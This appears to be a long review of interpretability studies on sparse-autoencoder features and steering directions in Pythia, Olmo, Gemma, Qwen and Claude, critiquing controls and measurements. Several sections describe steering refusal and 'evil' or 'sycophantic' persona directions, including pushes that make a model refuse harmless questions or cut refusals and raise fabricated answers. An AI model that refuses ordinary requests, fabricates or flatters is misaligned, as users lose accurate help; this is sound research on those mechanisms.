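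All of these intervals come from resampling 32 texts, so they show how much the effect of ablation varies between texts, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 49 control features. Repeating the ablation with many such sets would show whether the persistent group is really unusual.

Seed dependence could also explain why removing the persistent features does more harm to the model. A feature counts as persistent only if it appears in at least four separately trained dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found, in a single finished model, that features which reappear across seeds matter more to the model's predictions. Selecting for persistence may therefore select features that any dictionary would find, whatever their history in training. One could test this by training six dictionaries with different seeds on the final checkpoint, chaining them together as if they came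 from different steps, and removing the features that qualify as persistent. If this did just as much harm, the features' history would not be needed to explain it.

Two details of the procedure add to the uncertainty. Stecher and colleagues describe the ablation in one place as setting features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average, which can give different results for features that fire often. The dictionary for the last layer of Pythia-160M failed late in training, with only 37 features remaining active, all firing on every token. Replacing that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average, and ten times as much training data didn't fix this. If the baseline includes this layer, the model was badly damaged before anyone removed a feature.

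### Putting old directions into the final model

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the persistent features' decoder directions had changed in ways that matter. They replaced each feature's direction in the final dictionaries with its direction from step 1,000 and left everything else unchanged. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features altogether.

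This makes sense if the old and new directions are nearly unrelated. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length z. Removing it leaves a squared error of z². Replacing its direction with another that has cosine similarity c to the original leaves

2z²(1 − c)

which is larger than z² whenever c is below 0.5. The average similarity at step 1,000 was close to zero, so the swap both removes the right vector and adds a wrong one.

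Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's firing pattern settles early, while most of its importance depends on a direction that takes the rest of training to develop. The swap shows that the old directions don't work in the final model, but it can't isolate how much of the change happened in the model, because the two directions also come from separate, briefly trained dictionaries. Swapping in matched directions from a second dictionary trained on the final checkpoint would give a baseline. If that raised the loss by 0.5 nats, for example, at least part of the 0.96 nats would probably come from differences between dictionaries. It is also unclear what was swapped in for the 14 Pythia-160M features that didn't exist at step 1,000.

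Replacing only the encoder rows, which determine when the features fire, raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. So one can't use a detector from step 1,000 unchanged on the final model either, even if the feature still responds to the same texts.

### Predicting which features will last

If firing patterns settle early, they might help predict which features will last. Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a feature would be in the final persistent group from six of its properties at step 1,000, such as how broadly it fires. The AUROC was 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M.

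Despite the high AUROC, most of the top-ranked predictions were wrong. Only 37 of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M (1.2%) were future members. Of the 37 features with the highest scores, four were future members, a precision of 10.8%, which is about nine times better than chance. Finding 17 of the 37 future members would require examining the 370 highest-scoring features.

How broadly a feature fires accounts for most of the prediction. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features may last because they are useful in many contexts. But breadth probably also helped define the group, and a new dictionary may be more likely to find a broad feature again. The predictor could therefore be learning which features are easy to match.

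The same problem affects the claim that the persistent features organise the model's later development. By the end of training, 64% of active features in Pythia-160M either fired mostly when a persistent feature did, or were linked to one by a chain of features that each fired mostly when the next did. Stecher and colleagues interpret this as the scaffold recruiting new features. But a broad feature will overlap with many narrow ones anyway, so the natural comparison is the coverage of an equally broad group of features that didn't persist.

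### The costly features have unclear labels

An appendix describes how a language model labelled the 51 persistent features of Pythia-160M from the eight tokens that activated each one most. The model rated its confidence as high or medium for 32 features, including ones for causal nouns and for sentence openings such as "Although" and "However". The other 19 mostly seemed to respond to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and HTML separators.

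Removing the 19 unclear features raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55), while removing the 32 clearer ones raised it by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17). The unclear features therefore account for nearly all of the increase in loss from removing the group, although the intervals are too wide to establish how large the difference is. Stecher and colleagues point out that the clearer features still meet every condition for belonging to the scaffold. But on this measure, they matter no more than the narrow features in the control group.

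The labels of the unclear features may also be wrong. One feature's eight top tokens were all the character that replaces unreadable text. But a feature had to fire on at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled tokens to count as active, so this one probably also responds more weakly to many other tokens. A second language model agreed with the first on 18 of 20 labels, but it was given the same eight tokens, so it couldn't detect this problem. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activations would be a better guide to what these features do.

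A researcher who kept only the readable features would have discarded the 19 that mattered most and followed 32 whose removal barely changed the loss. It is safer to rank features by their effect on the output before labeling them, and to keep influential ones even if nobody can interpret them.

How to measure that effect depends on the behaviour. Loss averaged over all tokens can easily miss a feature that matters in rare situations. If removing a feature raised the loss by 2 nats on one token in 5,000, the average would rise by only 0.0004 nats. The clearer features could therefore still matter for particular tasks. A feature that fires only when the model is about to invent a name or a date might not enter this analysis, because it would probably fire on far fewer than one token in 200.

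## Steering one direction at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3

Stecher and colleagues found that feature directions from step 1,000 no longer worked in the finished Pythia models. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), Maruyama and Pace ask a similar question about a specific behaviour. They computed a direction for harmful requests at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, but steered only the final model, using the directions from six checkpoints. Each direction is the difference between two average activations rather than a sparse feature, so the method needs no dictionary.

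### Building the directions

Of the 39 checkpoints, 28 come from the main stage of pretraining, between steps 0 and 900,000, and seven from two shorter stages that follow it. The last four are the finished base model and three post-training versions: one fine-tuned on example responses (SFT), one trained on preferences between responses (DPO), and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint t, the direction is

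dₜ = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

The harmful prompts come from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, with 1,000 prompts each. The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Maruyama and Pace also computed a general direction from a mixture of all seven categories. They took all activations from layer 15, where the general direction separated the prompts best in the Instruct model.

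This method avoids having to match features across checkpoints, because the same prompts define the direction each time. But the direction captures every average difference between the two datasets, including differences in vocabulary and sentence structure. The choice of layer could also favour late checkpoints, since earlier checkpoints might represent harmfulness best in a different layer.

### High scores from an untrained model

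Maruyama and Pace measured how well each direction separates harmful from harmless test prompts. Near the start of training, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher. A model with random weights knows nothing about harm, so the direction must be picking up surface differences between the datasets. Maruyama and Pace checked this with other test prompts:

| Test prompts | AUROC near the start of training |
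|---|---|
| Unused prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts, reworded with different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, but near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Other harmful requests, and harmless versions with the same structure | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Other harmful requests, and harmless versions with a different structure | High again at some early checkpoints |

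The harmless versions with matching structure gave the most believable curve, which started near chance and mostly rose with training. Most studies lack such carefully matched prompts, and without them a high AUROC at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

A single control with shuffled labels can also mislead. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but individual runs varied widely at late checkpoints. If a shuffle happens to put 51% of the harmful prompts and 49% of the harmless ones in the "unsafe" group, the new direction contains 2% of the original one, plus noise. If harmful and harmless prompts are far apart in the late model, even that 2% can separate them well, and the opposite imbalance gives an AUROC far below 0.5.

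### Rotation during training

The directions rotated throughout training at an uneven pace. Their cosine similarities formed three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The largest shift came between the base model and SFT.

The directions for all seven categories rotated in nearly the same way, and the angles between them changed little after early pretraining. The average activation on harmless prompts moved at the same checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace infer that training mostly reorganised the whole representation, rather than each category separately. The directions grew longer early on, then shrank and settled at a stable length by about step 100,000 to 200,000.

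To test whether a direction still works after such changes, they used the direction from one checkpoint to classify prompts at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but poorly after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages, and the post-training directions worked on checkpoints back to about that step.

However, this test used the original datasets, so differences in wording could still explain the scores. The direction from the untrained model did poorly at early checkpoints but well at late ones, although it can't reflect anything learned about harm. The results are better evidence about when the model's coordinates became stable than about when it learned to recognise harmful requests.

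### Steering the final model

Maruyama and Pace added the directions to the Instruct model's activations at strengths of ±1, ±1.5 and ±2, once with the directions at their original lengths and once with their lengths scaled to the size of the residual stream. Half the test questions were harmful and half were harmless. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal, an answer or incoherent. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of the time.

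The earliest directions made the output incoherent at their original lengths, and after scaling they still had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects at low strengths. Post-training directions had much larger effects, and even small positive strengths raised refusals sharply.

Adding a direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% in some cases. Since half of the questions were harmless, the model must have been refusing those too, as one would expect if the direction made every request look harmful. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only modestly. This is partly because the baseline refusal rate was 31%, so it could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Maruyama and Pace suggest that perceived harm is only one of several causes of refusal, and caution that the refusal rate is an indirect measure of harmfulness.

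They report no random control for steering. The scaled early directions partly serve as one, because pushes of similar size along them don't reliably change refusals. A direction from shuffled labels at the same checkpoint would be a better comparison.

Rotation alone could explain why the early directions failed. If an old direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the Instruct model's own direction, a push of length 2 along the old direction moves the activation by only 0.6 along the Instruct direction and by about 1.9 at right angles to it. The experiment therefore shows which old directions still work in the final model, but not whether an early checkpoint used its own direction.

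### Making steering comparable across checkpoints

Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would address that question, but it raises the problem of how strongly to steer each one. A push of length 5 is half the length of an activation of length 10, but only a twentieth of the length of an activation of length 100.

This complicates a large negative result from Pythia. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained linear probes at eight checkpoints of each of six models and steered each checkpoint along its own probe's direction. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly. Yet at 43 of the 48 checkpoints, steering had no more effect than steering along random directions of the same length. Four of the five exceptions pushed the model away from the right answer, all within the first 2,000 steps. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions. Xun concludes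 that models represent information long before they use it.

However, the main results come from a push of length 1 at every checkpoint. In Pythia-12B, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the same push was 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it by the end. At this length, the push never changed the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and its closest competitor by more than 0.016, a change of less than 2% in the odds between the two. The push may have been too weak. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat across all tested strengths, which counts against this explanation, but strengths scaled to each checkpoint's activations would be a fairer test.

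Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scale the push in this way. They studied 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For the first three, the push was half the average activation length at the steered checkpoint. Even with this scaling, the push may not be equally strong at every checkpoint. In a second model, Apertus-8B, pushing towards "evil" by 0.5 times the average length made early checkpoints incoherent, so they used 0.2 there and 0.5 later. If the effect changes between those early and later checkpoints, the cause could be the model or the larger push.

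An early checkpoint may also lack the behaviour. To build a direction, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had each checkpoint continue texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character with the opposite trait. They kept only continuations that were coherent and showed the intended trait, then took the difference between the two average activations. The earliest checkpoints produced too little usable text to give a direction, so the curves start with a gap. A gap is better than a recorded effect of zero, because the representation may exist before the model can write well enough to express it. Refusal is similarly hard to study early in pretraining, because the model has probably not learned to refuse. So is hallucination if a checkpoint can hardly answer any questions correctly.

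Usable directions appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction worked early for "evil" but barely worked for "humorous", even by the end. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as random and shuffled controls, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran with three seeds each at five checkpoints.

They then applied the directions to later models. Even the early directions steered the Instruct model, although the first ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final pretraining versions. Maruyama and Pace's directions became useful in the same Instruct model only from about step 100,000, or roughly 420 billion tokens. The two studies used different prompts and measured different behaviours, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that when in training a direction starts to work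 depends heavily on how researchers build and test it.

A direction can also be computed from the change between two checkpoints. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) takes the average activation of the SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts without a biasing cue and subtracts the base version's average on the same prompts. Adding this difference to the base model at one layer raised the rate at which it followed such cues from 18% to 87%, while a random direction of about the same length left the rate at 18%. This is strong evidence that the shift can produce the behaviour, although the control used only one random direction.

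### Varying the strength

Testing a single steering strength can be misleading even within one model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) recommend testing a grid that varies both the strength and what the experimenter adds: a single feature, a set of features, or a random direction. They mainly studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. They labelled SAE features from the answers that activated them most, then steered with those features.

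Two of the Qwen features responded very differently:

| Feature and label | Share of answers with | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26221, AI self-disclaimer | A disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| 22082, humans creating art | Philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

Adding feature 26221 at +500 often switched the model to a contemplative voice. If the feature promoted disclaimers, adding it should have kept them common. The label describes when the feature fires, but it doesn't predict the effect of strong steering. An experimenter who tested only −1000 would have seen disclaimers almost disappear and accepted the label.

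Heavy repetition weakens the Qwen example. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of it, compared with 89 without steering. Gemma's feature 3997, also labelled as a disclaimer, gave cleaner text. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, while answers written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The label explains the fall in disclaimers but not the rise in "we", so it was incomplete rather than wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other clear case, partly because steering strong enough to change the text's style also made it repetitive. How often labels fail in this way is unknown.

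Broken text can also look like a successful intervention. With another Qwen feature, philosophical vocabulary fell to 1% at +1000, but 89% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. Common checks for repeated words and very short outputs catch such extreme cases but miss recycled phrases. For feature 26221 at +500, they flagged no answers, although lexical variety had fallen to 46% of normal. Steering studies should therefore report lexical variety or human ratings of the text alongside the target behaviour.

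### Features that matter only as a set

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also subtracted three Qwen features linked to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. At −500, subtracting any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three sometimes produced text with the layout of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features can replace one another but are jointly necessary for meaningful content.

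Adding three directions also makes a longer push. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 have a sum of length √3, or about 1.73. These three point slightly the same way, so the length is 1.91, and −500 for the set is comparable to about −955 for a single feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared interventions of similar total size:

| Subtracted from Qwen's activations | Answers with placeholder codes |
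|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 |

The set's effect clearly differs from that of random directions, so the size of the push alone can't explain the result. It is less certain that the set's effect differs from the single feature's, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and, in Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting a single feature at matched size damaged the text about as much as subtracting three.

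"Necessary" is also too strong, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with the features and didn't ablate them. Setting the three features to zero would better test whether the model needs them. Doing so might hardly affect a recipe, because the features were chosen for firing more on introspective answers than on practical instructions.

Random directions also do damage, reducing lexical variety in Qwen by about a third at −1000. A useful control therefore has to show either a different kind of damage from the candidate features, as the placeholder codes do, or clearly less damage.

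### Choosing features to steer

Researchers often rank features by how much their activations differ between texts with and without a behaviour, then steer with the top ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested several such rankings on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. Steering improved quickly as they added features, then mostly levelled off or got worse. They also made 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

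With 32 attempts, a few sets would probably win by luck even if the ranking were fairly good. Every set also included the top 50 features, so the test shows that the ranking isn't optimal, but not that the highest-ranked features steer badly. Liu and colleagues attribute the missed features to feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among several similar features and only some get high scores. Adding features whose directions were similar to those of the top features usually helped, mostly by one or two percentage points.

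Steering can also have side effects that such rankings don't measure. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models. Simple statistics could partly predict which features would act consistently across texts and disturb few others. The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was how crowded the space around the feature's direction was. In Pythia-70M, the feature's direct effect on token scores best predicted how much it disturbed other features. A selection rule fitted on the final checkpoint may therefore need refitting for earlier ones.

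### SAE features against simpler methods

Liu and colleagues also compared SAE features with a plain difference of average activations, the method Maruyama and Pace used. These are the success rates when both methods use average differences, either directly or to select SAE features:

| Model and task | No steering | Plain difference | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38% | 64% | 68% |
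| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 63% | 68% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 39% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 63% | 71% | 74% |

SAE features did better in five of the six cases. On Llama's sentiment task, they also reduced a fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while the plain difference reduced it to 4.37, so part of that gain may come from stronger steering.

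SAE steering had done much worse on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that rates steered responses on fluency, on following the instruction and on including a target concept. SAE features scored below simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B with two changes. They labelled features using the topic tags that people had given to Stack Exchange posts, and they tuned the strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Prompting the model still worked better.

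Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features and their public labels, and the scores were close to the poor original ones. Better selection and labelling therefore probably account for much of the improvement. Their own labels predicted the effects of steering well even without the step that selected features by their effect on the output. This result is more encouraging than the disclaimer examples from Qwen and Gemma. The kind of feature may explain the difference. A feature that fires on baseball posts can plausibly promote words about baseball, while one that fires on disclaimers could affect style in many ways.

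Prompting is the more practical way to control a finished model, but it can't show whether a particular feature affects the output. It would also be a poor baseline for early checkpoints, which have not yet learned to follow instructions.

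## Known-entity features and the decision to answer

A model asked about an obscure basketball player can answer correctly, admit that it doesn't know, or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that influence which of these happens. They studied one kind of hallucination, in which the model invents facts about a person, film, city or song it knows nothing about. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, and they repeated much of the work on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared only two training stages, the base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it.

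### Choosing features by their worst score

Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Do I Know This Entity?*, lists about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers tested the base model on several facts about each entity, using prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can guess a fact correctly, or miss every fact tested about a film even though it has learned other facts about it.

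They then ran the base model's SAEs on the last token of each entity's name. For feature i and entity type t, the separation score is

sᵢ,ₜ = (share of known entities on which i fires) − (share of unknown entities on which i fires)

A feature that fires on 70% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for players. For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the rate on unknown entities minus the rate on known ones. Each feature's final score is its lowest score among the four entity types, and the feature with the highest final score across all layers is selected.

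Suppose feature A scores 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs, while feature B scores 0.5 for all four. The rule picks B, even though A has the higher average (0.7 against 0.5), because a high score for one type can come from a shortcut. A feature for the NBA would separate famous players from obscure ones without having anything to do with whether the model can correctly answer questions about them, but it would fail on cities. The rule can't exclude shortcuts that work for every type, such as how common the words in a name are. Ferrando and colleagues also dropped features that fire on more than 2% of random text.

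The winning features respond to small changes in a name. The known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature fired only 6% of the time, but its unknown-entity feature fired 53% of the time, missing almost half of the songs. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a similar difference on 800 held-out entities, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature.

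The features might instead measure how predictable a name is, since "Jordan" is an easy guess after "Michael". On ordinary web text, the preprint reports negligible correlations between each feature's activation and the probability the model gave to the token, 0.067 for the known-entity feature and 0.000 for the other. The second figure is reassuring, but the first is less so because the known-entity feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare feature can't have a large correlation. If the feature were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Comparing known and unknown entities with equally predictable names would be a better test.

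### Steering towards refusals and inventions

To test the features' effect, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They scaled the direction to a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the norm of the residual stream. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

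Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and steering with the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. For comparison, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength. The entity features had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't lower refusals.

They also edited the chat model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply. Unlike zeroing the feature, this edit erases the whole direction. They ran the random control for the steering but not for this edit.

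There is weaker evidence that steering makes the model invent facts. The unsteered model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. With the known-entity feature added, it described a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Refusals fell only slightly, though, which suggests that this example isn't typical.

Counting refusals by stock phrases also inflates the main result. Che and Li repeated the steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions. By the original stock-phrase rule, refusals rose from 32.5% to 92.3%. They then checked a language model judge against two human annotators and used it to count every reply that declined, expressed uncertainty or rejected the question without giving an answer. This count rose from 33% to 79%. At least 53 of the steered replies contained a refusal phrase but were not refusals.

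The preprint shows that replies can change erratically as the steering strength varies. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up an answer, Berlin. With steering, it declined at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, declined again at 600, and produced a garbled instruction about baseball at 1,100. The invention at 500 fell within the range that the researchers chose for producing refusals.

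Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features work through attention. In Gemma, certain heads in later layers read facts from the name and move them to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the model knew the entity. The preprint compares the average change across later heads with the change from each of ten random features:

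| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more than | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 random features | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The explanation is plausible for the 2B model and for Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature doesn't fit it, but the second-ranked one does, beating nine of ten. If the explanation is right, steering may cause refusals by blocking the model's access to facts it has, not only by changing its decision about whether to use them.

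### From the base model to the chat model

The SAEs come from the base model, but their features change refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model already detected unfamiliar names and that fine-tuning connected this detector to refusing. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions that, to reduce hallucinations, fine-tuning included examples that encourage refusals.

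This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment tests only part of it. It shows that the chat model responds to strong steering along a direction from the base model, but not that fine-tuning connected that direction to refusal or that the chat model relies on the connection. Steering a series of checkpoints from the fine-tuning run would show when the direction starts to raise refusals. Holding the feature at zero during fine-tuning would be a stronger test. If training needs this detector, refusals on unknown entities should then develop more slowly or not at all.

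In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a more detailed version of the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features activate or suppress others on individual prompts. When they gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it had no record of him.

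Features that fire on almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. Features for known entities and known answers suppress it, which is why the model answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

Interventions supported most of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

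The account may also explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model had learned to recognise his name but hadn't learned which papers he wrote. Suppressing these features enough made the model refuse to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues' selection rule can't separate these two things because it labels the whole entity. A player counts as known if the model can name his teams, even if it can't say where he was born. They separately searched for features that differ between right and wrong answers, excluding refusals. The best one in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, fires on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. They report no causal test of this feature, so it is only a candidate.

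### Effects within the normal range

Strong steering can make a model do things that a feature never causes by itself. Che and Li measured how far the published steering pushes Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature. Its activation reached about 118, while the highest value on 400 ordinary questions was 31.7. They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name:

| Edit to the unknown-entity feature | Refusals before | Refusals after |
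|---|---|---|
| Published steering at several tokens, to about 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| One token, set to about 118 | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| One token, set to about 15.5, near the top of the normal range | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The 1.5-point increase in the last row could be chance. The model does respond to some edits of normal size. When Che and Li set a general refusal direction to the value it usually has on refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

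They also swapped feature values within 148 pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model refused questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the question about the known entity reproduced 12% of this gap, and doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5%. Copying in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the gap, respectively. None of the four effects clearly differed from zero. By contrast, in the same kind of test, 147 subject-verb agreement features that Marks and colleagues had identified in Pythia-70M accounted for about 95% of the preference for one verb form over the other.

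These results are strong evidence that neither feature, at this one token, largely decides whether the chat model answers, but they don't rule out a wider role. In another of Che and Li's tests, zeroing the general refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights also acts everywhere, so its large effect is consistent with the small effects of the swaps. Zeroing the feature alone wherever it is active, and comparing the effect with that of zeroing random features of similar activity, would help show how much the model depends on it.

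A direction can detect a property very well but steer the model poorly. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separated fake entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding it barely raised refusals and made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name and drowns out the signal that the entity is unfamiliar. Rotating the direction by 15 degrees towards one that does steer refusals raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60%. The gap between detecting and steering appeared in all four models tested and was already there before instruction tuning. This complicates the idea that the base model contains a ready-made mechanism, since the fine-tuned model may have inherited a detector without a usable connection to the output.

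### A replication that made answers worse

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested whether the features could improve calibration. A well-calibrated model here is one that answers when it would be correct and refuses otherwise.

The detection result held up. The best feature, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814. But two simpler methods did at least as well, with a logistic regression on the next layer's activations scoring 0.887 and a plain difference of average activations scoring 0.859. The confidence intervals of the SAE feature (0.731 to 0.898) and the regression (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, so Vicentino treats the two as equivalent. The SAE's advantage is that people can interpret its features.

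Steering with the single best feature did not affect the calibration of refusals. Vicentino then ablated the 200 top-ranked features together, and the effect differed from that of random sets of 200 by 4 to 8 standard deviations. By the usual standard, this would be convincing evidence of a calibration mechanism.

A language model then judged whether the answers were correct. These are the results for entities labelled as known, with the last row obtained by subtraction:

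| Reply | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Refusal or anything else | 30% | 23% |

The intervention raised wrong answers by 15 points and lowered correct answers by 8 and the remaining replies by 7. If most of the remaining replies were refusals, someone who counted only refusals would have seen the model refuse less often on entities it supposedly knows, and could have mistaken this for better calibration. Experiments of this kind therefore need separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

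The random control couldn't have revealed the problem, because it shows only that the chosen features do something random ones don't, not what they do. Unless the random sets matched the candidates in how often they fire, the control may also have been weak, since most of the random features would have been inactive.

Vicentino concludes that the ablation identifies a circuit that induces hallucination. However, general damage to the model's memory would produce the same pattern, because a model that loses access to facts but keeps answering will also give more wrong answers. Measuring the effect on questions unrelated to named entities would help distinguish the two explanations.

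The starting accuracy is a bigger problem. Before any intervention, only 8% of replies about "known" entities were correct, and of the replies that gave an answer, only about one in nine was right. A model with 27 billion parameters should do far better on entities it knows. Perhaps the labels didn't match the questions, the judge was too strict, or the question format kept the model from answering properly. A test of calibration needs a model that often answers correctly, so that it can show whether an intervention preserves those answers. The fall to 0% could also reflect the loss of just one correct answer, if the sample was 13, the smallest that gives these percentages. In a sample of 100, it would mean eight.

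### Fewer refusals, with correct answers intact

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) treats correct answers, wrong answers and refusals as separate outcomes. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% correctly, answered 51% wrongly and refused 19%. Kazei looked at the model's state just before it starts to reply, found directions that separate refusals from wrong answers, and pushed the state along those directions.

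Pushing the model away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but the originally correct answers stayed correct. In Vicentino's result the correct answers disappeared, a difference that a count of refusals alone would not show. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

Pushing the model towards refusal supports that reading. Most wrong answers now began like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third ended as one. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the reply to start with the same opening, without changing the model's internal state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals, but only when the push was larger than the internal state. With smaller pushes, it completed 30% to 40%. Scoring only the first token would therefore greatly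 overstate such effects.

Kazei also looked for an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B that marks wrong answers, but found no concentrated one. Kazei suggests that the model confabulates by default when a fact is missing, so confabulation requires no dedicated feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the default is to refuse. The two models were fine-tuned differently, so both accounts could be right.

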